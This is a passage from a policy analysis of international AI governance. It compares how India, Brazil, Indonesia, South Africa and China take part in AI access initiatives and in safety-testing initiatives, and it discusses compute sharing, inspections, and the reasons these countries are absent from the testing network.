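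Supporters reply that the rules can be narrow and apply equally to everyone. Stauffacher would base obligations on what a system can do, whoever built it, so a model from California would face the same tests as one from Bangalore. This is a good answer if inspectors can also enter American and Chinese laboratories. A further safeguard would be to give recipients half the votes on how to spend the money, as on the ozone fund's committee.

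### Promises that suppliers can break

Rich countries have a poor record on promises of this kind. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income. Some proposed texts would require even less. The draft treaty *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), for example, would oblige states only to "collaborate in good-faith" on sharing the benefits of AI. In June 2026, the United States showed that it could end foreign access to a model in one evening.

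Most of the penalties in these proposals would also work poorly against a supplier. South Africa could lose its chips if it broke the rules, but it would have nothing comparable to withhold if the United States stopped delivering. Taiwan or the Netherlands could put pressure on the American chip industry, but neither is likely to do so on South Africa's behalf.

In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) want the G7 to establish "enforceable guarantees" of safe and durable access to computing power, data, models and platforms. Their paper has co-authors at institutions in Brazil, India and South Africa. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests ways to make such guarantees believable, including agreed penalties and valuable assets held by a third party. For example, the United States could deposit money before Indonesia accepted limits, and Indonesia would collect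 it if its access stopped. The two sides could also proceed in small, reversible steps, so that neither gave up much before the other had delivered.

These methods may fail if one country's AI becomes so powerful that the country would lose almost nothing by breaking a promise. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists possible remedies for that situation as an open research question. Until someone has an answer, countries have good reason to prefer benefits that nobody can take back, such as trained staff, data centres on their own territory and downloaded models.

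### Access that spreads danger

Those benefits are also the most dangerous for the supplier to give. O'Keefe warns that a country could leave the agreement and keep the chips and models it had received. Dennis and colleagues add that sharing could bring more developers into competition at the frontier, which could push all of them to spend less time on testing.

A supplier could reduce the risk of sharing AI by offering specialised models for health care, general models a few generations old, or computing power that can run models but not train large ones. It could also provide frontier models over the internet and block harmful requests, though this would leave the recipient more dependent on the supplier. A sensible agreement might permanently transfer the low-risk tools and allow only supervised access to the most capable models.

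Withholding AI has risks too. Gomes argues that people who lose legal access turn to smuggled chips, unsupervised models and foreign providers. For example, American prosecutors broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. A country inside an agreement has a reason to report problems and let inspectors in. This supports supervised access but does not show that sharing the most dangerous models would be safe.

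### What inspectors could check

The most ambitious bargains depend on chips that can measure their own use or prove how a developer trained a model, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that chips cannot yet do either reliably enough to support a treaty. Stauffacher acknowledges that a fixed compute threshold becomes a poorer guide to danger as better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power. If the rules cover only systems that exceed both a compute threshold and a capability threshold, a dangerous but very efficient model could escape them.

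Inspectors could begin with simpler checks. Belfield suggests confirming that companies have published the safety documents they promised, and comparing these with government testers' findings. Later, inspectors could visit the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen racks of chips for tampering, without seeing the companies' trade secrets. The IAEA took more than a decade to agree on its model for comprehensive inspections. AI inspections may be needed sooner, but rewards could increase as the checks improve. Countries could receive training and money for publishing test results, and large chip deliveries only once inspections work.

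Even good inspections cannot force a powerful state to comply. Finke assumes that such states would obey mainly to protect their reputations, and that they would want to be able to withdraw. He recommends requiring four months' notice for withdrawal so that other members could respond before a rival caught up. Four months is roughly the fastest that a company has built a frontier data centre. Developing countries could ask for the same notice before a supplier ends access, which would give a hospital in Jakarta time to move to another model.

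## Where India, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and China stand on both agendas

The five countries belong to most of the bodies that discuss access to AI, but to almost none of those that test it for dangers. In most cases the reason for their absence is not public. Counts of signatures depend heavily on which texts the researchers chose, though writers often quote them as proof that these countries are excluded.

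### Three counts of participation

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of an expert group that advised the UN Secretary-General, compares countries' participation in seven AI initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly in the Global South, were party to none.

The seven initiatives were the OECD AI principles, the G20 AI principles, the drafting of a Council of Europe treaty, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a G7 ministers' statement, the Bletchley declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement. Only the G7's seven members could be party to a G7 statement, so no other country could have appeared in all seven. None of the five large developing economies is among the 118, because all five belong to the G20. The count is good evidence about smaller and poorer countries, but it gives little information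 about India or Brazil.

It also leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. A country among the 118 may therefore have accepted several international texts on AI.

The *Global Index for AI Safety*, published in February 2025 by a team led by the Beijing researcher Yi Zeng, compares 40 countries on their laws, institutions, research and international participation. In a later report, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh used the index to find that only six of the 40 had signed all five key safety declarations and initiatives: Britain, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. India, Indonesia and China had signed two, Brazil one and South Africa none.

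Two of the five items are declarations on military AI, and a third is the first meeting of the network of testing institutes, not a text governments could sign. The other two are the Bletchley declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement. Twenty of the 40 countries, including India and Indonesia, signed both. The share of countries that take a full part in safety work can therefore be put at 15% or 50%, depending on which items are counted.

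The newest comparison is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which Zeng also helped lead. It measures preparation for the risks of frontier AI, rather than counting signatures, and covers 24 countries, including all five, up to 31 August 2026. The researchers used public information to check 130 items, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They grouped the items into 22 indicators and graded each country on every indicator.

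High-income countries scored highest on average. The upper-middle-income group, which includes Brazil, China, Indonesia and South Africa, scored about the same overall as the group of India, Egypt and Ethiopia. These averages are a poor guide to any single country, since China has little in common with Thailand as an AI developer, or India with Ethiopia. The method also favours governments that publish a lot.

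### What signatures fail to measure

More than half of the 24 countries had fairly stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies, according to the World Internet Conference. Fewer than 30% had them for warning other countries about risks and holding joint exercises, and only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents. Thirteen of the 24 are rich, so the gap between joining international bodies and cooperating on risks and incidents is not confined to developing countries.

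Counting signatures also gives equal weight to very different commitments. A government can sign a voluntary declaration in an afternoon, while joining a testing exercise takes months of staff time. Counting domestic rules can similarly hide how many are non-binding. The EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that countries in the Global South now cover an average of 4.7 topics in a global index of responsible AI, up from 2.5 in the first edition, but that 78% of their frameworks are non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North.

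Most counts of participation in international AI initiatives leave out those led by China. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) estimates that around 40 states joined workshops under China's 2023 governance initiative, and that around 100 took part in a related group on capacity building. China did not publish a full list for the workshops, so researchers cannot easily include them. A country that appears isolated in Western counts may therefore have been working with China during the same period.

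A blank in a table doesn't show why the entry is missing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds the same problem in surveys of national law.

### Membership in December 2026

The table uses the latest published lists. "Member" includes countries that signed a text or took part in the UN Dialogue. "Shut out" appears only where an organiser's decision, an entry rule or a group's purpose kept the country out. The last three columns cover the initiatives mainly concerned with risk. WAICO is China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and Pax Silica is the American-led supply-chain coalition.

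| Country | UN Dialogue | New Delhi declaration | G20 | BRICS | GPAI | WAICO | Pax Silica | Testing network | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Member | Member | Member | Member | Member | Stayed out | Member | Reason unknown | Reason unknown | Reason unknown |
| Brazil | Member | Member | Member | Member | Member | Member | Reason unknown | Reason unknown | Reason unknown | Reason unknown |
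| Indonesia | Member | Member | Member | Member | Reason unknown | Member | Reason unknown | Reason unknown | Reason unknown | Reason unknown |
| South Africa | Member | Reason unknown | Shut out in 2026 | Member | Reason unknown | Member | Reason unknown | Reason unknown | Member | Reason unknown |
| China | Member | Member | Member | Member | Shut out | Member | Shut out | Reason unknown | Reason unknown | Reason unknown |

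The five countries fill 25 of the 35 places in the first seven columns, but only one of the 15 in the last three, South Africa's signature on the Norwegian and Finnish Call. The gap would be narrower if the columns also included the Bletchley declaration, which four of them signed, and the US–China incident channel. The five would then fill six of the 25 places in the risk initiatives. They are willing to sign general statements about danger, but have hardly any part in the testing.

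The three cases marked "shut out" involve South Africa and China. South Africa remains a member of the G20, but the United States kept it out of the 2026 meetings. GPAI admits countries on the basis of shared values. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, published by MP-IDSA, a research institute funded by India's defence ministry, describes China as excluded from GPAI. Pax Silica exists largely to make its members less dependent on Chinese suppliers. China was probably unwelcome in the testing network too, but there is no public record of it asking to join or being refused.

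Each of the five countries can pay for a delegation and sign a declaration, so the table lists none of them as unable to take part. What they can contribute after joining depends on their domestic resources.

### India

Apart from China, India has by far the largest public supply of AI chips of the five countries. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about ₹104 billion ($1.25 billion) over five years, and in early 2026 the mission's pool had more than 38,000 GPUs. The mission also supports Indian companies that train their own models, including Sarvam AI.

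India's pool of chips is large enough to help other countries. At the New Delhi summit, the Kenyan technologist Shikoh Gitau estimated that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) a year and can get only about 5% of that, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). India's pool could supply about 333 million GPU-hours a year if every chip ran all the time, so Africa's estimated need is less than 1% of it. Gitau's estimate seems low for a whole continent and may leave out most commercial demand, but India could meet ten times that need with a small share of its chips.

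India has proposed a platform called MAITRI for sharing computing power, data and models. It would be voluntary, and each country could adapt it. Shaun Seow, who runs an alliance of Asian philanthropies, said that delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds make it impractical to share computing between India and Indonesia. Such delays matter for applications that respond to users in real time, but much less for training a model, because no user is waiting for an answer. Laws that keep data within a country's borders are probably the bigger obstacle.

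India is much weaker on testing. The IT minister announced a safety institute in January 2025, with a small centre to coordinate work at universities and other research bodies. National guidelines published that November gave the institute a role in testing and advice. India has funded research on subjects such as deepfakes and bias, but its public record of testing frontier models does not compare with Britain's or Singapore's.

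India clearly has enough researchers to staff an institute, so a shortage of them doesn't explain its absence from the testing network. The *Global Index for AI Safety* counted 784 Indian publications on AI safety, more than for network members Singapore (745), France (729), South Korea (653) or Japan (604). However, India has many more researchers than Singapore, and the count comes from a keyword search, which doesn't measure the papers' quality.

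India can also afford an AI safety institute. Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its own, equal to about 3% of the IndiaAI Mission's budget. The Indian government has preferred to spend on chips and models, which help Indian companies directly.

India has no general AI law. Its 2025 guidelines rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, although rules from February 2026 require online platforms to label AI-generated content. This approach makes it easier for companies to grow, but no Indian law requires testing of advanced models, so a national institute would have no such requirement to enforce.

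India's diplomacy follows the same preference. In its advice for the New Delhi summit, MP-IDSA favoured accountable voluntary mechanisms and outcomes that were workable at home and served India's strategic interests. India has gained much of what it wanted on these terms, including a summit, a seat in Pax Silica and a large pool of chips, but it cannot check an American or Chinese model for itself.

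### Brazil

Brazil has put more emphasis on law. In December 2024, the Senate passed a general AI bill that would ban some uses and require impact assessments for high-risk systems. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models would have to assess the models' risks, and companies would have to report serious incidents. The bill would also make developers pay for copyrighted material they use for training. The national data protection authority would coordinate enforcement.

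The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, which set up a special committee but had not voted by the end of 2025. Any changes the Chamber makes must go back to the Senate. National elections took up much of 2026, and the Chamber's own record is the place to check the bill's exact status.

Brazil's bill could do more for the country's place in international safety work than signing another declaration would. Its duty to report incidents would give Brazil information that other governments want, and its duty to assess models would create a need for testers. If the bill fails, Brazil will keep arguing for strong global rules without having adopted such rules at home.

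Brazil's data protection authority has shown that it can act without a new law. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI. It lifted the ban about two months later, after Meta agreed to inform users and make it easier for them to object. Having a regulator that can make one of the world's largest companies change its plans helps Brazil on the risk agenda, although examining a company's use of data requires different skills from testing a model for dangerous abilities.

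On access, Brazil's AI plan for 2024–2028 set out about R$23 billion (roughly $4 billion) in spending, around three times the budget of India's mission, though the figures are not directly comparable because a large part of Brazil's money supports innovation in companies. The plan includes a major upgrade to the Santos Dumont supercomputer. Brazil still has nothing comparable to India's shared pool for startups, and private developers such as Maritaca AI have done much of the work on Portuguese models.

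Brazil's government wants more than computing power. Inter-American Dialogue's *AI in the Global South* reports that Beatriz Vasconcellos, a digital official in the president's office, divides AI sovereignty into control over data, operations, technology and governance. Her colleague Luanna Roncaratti described a framework for assessing the risks of AI in public services and counted about 30 cooperation agreements with other governments and institutions. These agreements give Brazil many partners who could help train evaluators.

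Brazil has no dedicated institute to send to a testing exercise. The *Global Index for AI Safety* counted 277 Brazilian publications on safety, about a third of India's total but enough to suggest that the country has specialists to draw on. A small team at the data protection authority or a public university could start by testing open-weight models in Portuguese.

### Indonesia and South Africa

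Indonesia has been more willing to regulate its own market than to take part in joint testing. In January 2026 it blocked xAI's chatbot Grok after users made sexual deepfakes with it, then restored access under conditions about three weeks later. The government could act without a testing institute because the harm was already visible, but a hidden ability to help with cyberattacks would have been much harder for it to detect.

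Indonesia has had a national AI strategy since 2020. In 2025 it worked on a roadmap and ethics rules but had no general AI law. Companies provide much of its AI capacity. Indosat, a telecoms operator, and the technology group GoTo developed Sahabat-AI, a family of open models for Indonesian and regional languages. Indonesia signed both civilian safety texts in Zeng's index, so its later absence from the Call and the Paris Call does not seem to reflect general indifference to risk.

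Political interest can change much faster than a country's index score, and South Africa's position is the opposite of what its score would suggest. It had joined none of the five safety items by February 2025. Nineteen months later, it was the only one of the five large developing economies to have signed the Call, and its president had set out the group's most detailed proposal for independent testing.

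South Africa has a public computing centre and good university researchers, but no dedicated safety institute that could carry out what President Ramaphosa proposed. It published a national policy framework in August 2024, but Okolo and Raji do not include it among the 13 African countries that had introduced an AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025, a list that includes much smaller Lesotho. The omission probably reflects how they classified the framework, and is another reason to treat such counts with caution.

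### China

China has the strongest domestic capacity of the five on both agendas. It came third of 40 countries in the *Global Index for AI Safety*, behind the United States and Britain, with 72.7 points out of 100. The other four scored between 23.9 and 27.5. China was the only one of the five for which the index listed a national safety institution, a network of Chinese research bodies. Chinese researchers accounted for 28.8% of the safety publications, slightly more than the Americans' 28.1%.

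A Beijing team compiled the index, but its results on research are plausible given how much China publishes on AI in general. Some of its choices are odd, such as counting an Argentine security ministry unit that uses AI against crime as a national AI safety institution. This helped Argentina finish just above India.

China also has more binding rules than the other four. The World Internet Conference lists measures on generative AI services, chatbots that imitate human relationships and the labelling of AI-generated content, as well as a 2026 policy on AI agents. Chinese regulators can therefore require companies to do things that Indian regulators can only recommend.

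Chinese companies have sometimes joined safety work when their government did not. China declined to sign the Seoul declaration in 2024, but the Beijing startup Zhipu AI joined the company commitments made at the same summit, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). The other signatories could accept a Chinese company's promise without letting the Chinese government take part in their tests. Chinese developers that want customers abroad to trust them can still make such commitments.

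China's position on access is just as strong. Alibaba's Qwen models had three billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama across 2026, according to The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. Any joint testing programme that omits Chinese models will therefore miss many of the systems developing countries use.

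### Are the leaders on safety missing from access work?

Britain, Canada and Norway lead on risk control, and none of them belongs to BRICS or WAICO. BRICS chooses its own members, but all three could have joined WAICO, so their absence from it does not show that leading on risk control excludes a country from work on access.

They take part in most other forums. Britain and Canada are in the G20, and all three can attend the UN Dialogue and work through GPAI. Britain endorsed the Trusted AI Commons in New Delhi and co-founded Pax Silica, which did not include Canada. Canada signed the 2025 Paris summit's statement on inclusive AI, which Britain refused to sign.

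Rich countries can also support access by funding it, without joining an access body. At the time of the Bletchley Park summit, Britain, Canada and other donors announced £80 million for AI projects in developing countries, mainly in Africa. Norway is among the few rich countries that exceed the UN's target for foreign aid. Such funding is small compared with the cost of data centres, but it gives donors a say in which projects go ahead.

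Countries that lead on AI risk also lose much less by staying out of an access body than countries that lead on access lose by staying out of the testing network. A British hospital loses nothing if Britain is not in WAICO, because it can download Chinese open-weight models anyway. But outside the testing network, India cannot take part in testing exercises or see unpublished results, so it does not get the network's full protection.

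Norway's example also suggests that a country can lead on safety without belonging to an established group. In February 2025, Norway and Finland had joined none of the five safety items in Zeng's index. They scored 22.8 and 20.0, below all five large developing economies. Neither had its own seat in the testing network. But in September 2026 they launched the Call, whose requests to companies went further than those in any earlier summit declaration. India or Brazil could have started a similar initiative without anyone's permission, though they might have found it harder to recruit leaders in Europe.

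### Exclusion, choice, capacity or rivalry

Deliberate exclusion is the explanation that best fits the testing network's membership. Its founders chose the members rather than taking open applications. Their choices did not closely follow technical capacity and seem to have depended more on trust between governments. Australia took part in the first meeting in November 2024, although Zeng's index still listed no Australian safety institution three months later. China had one but did not take part.

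None of the five large developing economies helped draft the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Eleven states from outside the organisation took part in the negotiations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Five were Latin American, but Brazil was not among them, and the other six were rich OECD states. None of the eleven came from Africa, South or Southeast Asia, or mainland East Asia.

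But choosing members from among friendly countries does not amount to a decision to exclude others. There is no evidence that the network rejected an application from India, Brazil, Indonesia or South Africa. It admitted Kenya, and both the Call and the Paris Call were open to further signatures. Exclusion also cannot explain why so few of the five have built their own institutes, since they needed no foreign approval to do so.

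Strategic choice explains India's positions well. India stayed out of a Chinese organisation it could have joined, joined an American coalition and asked for voluntary measures at its own summit. Each time it avoided obligations and kept its options open. Brazil has also been consistent, preferring forums linked to the UN or to other developing countries. But neither country's preference is a good reason to stay out of the testing network, since joining binds a government to very little and would give both countries useful information. If they chose not to ask to join, they may have thought their few specialists should work on chips, jobs and domestic law instead.

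Limited capacity is the usual explanation for developing countries' positions. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) argue that concentrated infrastructure raises the cost of entry and that concentrated capital and models deepen dependence on a few countries and firms. They add that these pressures are widening the gaps within the Global South, as some countries build their own capacity while small island states fall far behind. An explanation for the whole group is therefore unlikely to explain India's position well.

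A lack of money or talent cannot be the main cause for the five, since Kenya joined the testing network and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Call with far fewer resources. But India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa do lack standing teams with a mandate to test advanced models, so they would start as junior partners if they joined the network. This weakness results largely from their governments' priorities, and a few million dollars a year would do much to fix it.

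Rivalry between the United States and China accounts for most of China's absences and also divides the other four countries. India belongs to Pax Silica but not WAICO, while Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa belong to WAICO but not Pax Silica. The State Department's draft letter to its partners warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", though The Next Web points out that it named neither China nor WAICO.

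However, rivalry does not explain who signed the Call, since three WAICO members signed it. Brazil and Indonesia could have signed too, and the public evidence does not show why they did not.

The reasons therefore differ by country. Rivalry best explains China's absence, and choice best explains India's, with the slow start on India's institute as a second cause. South Africa has faced open exclusion from the G20 but still joined the most demanding safety declaration. For Brazil, a preference for the UN and the lack of a testing body are both plausible reasons. The evidence on Indonesia is too thin to favour any explanation. The way the testing network's founders selected its members also affected all five countries.

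India could, at fairly low cost, help settle whether it is being excluded from the network by opening a working institute, publishing a few competent tests and applying to join. A refusal would be strong evidence of exclusion, while an acceptance would suggest that India could have joined earlier if it had built the institute and applied.
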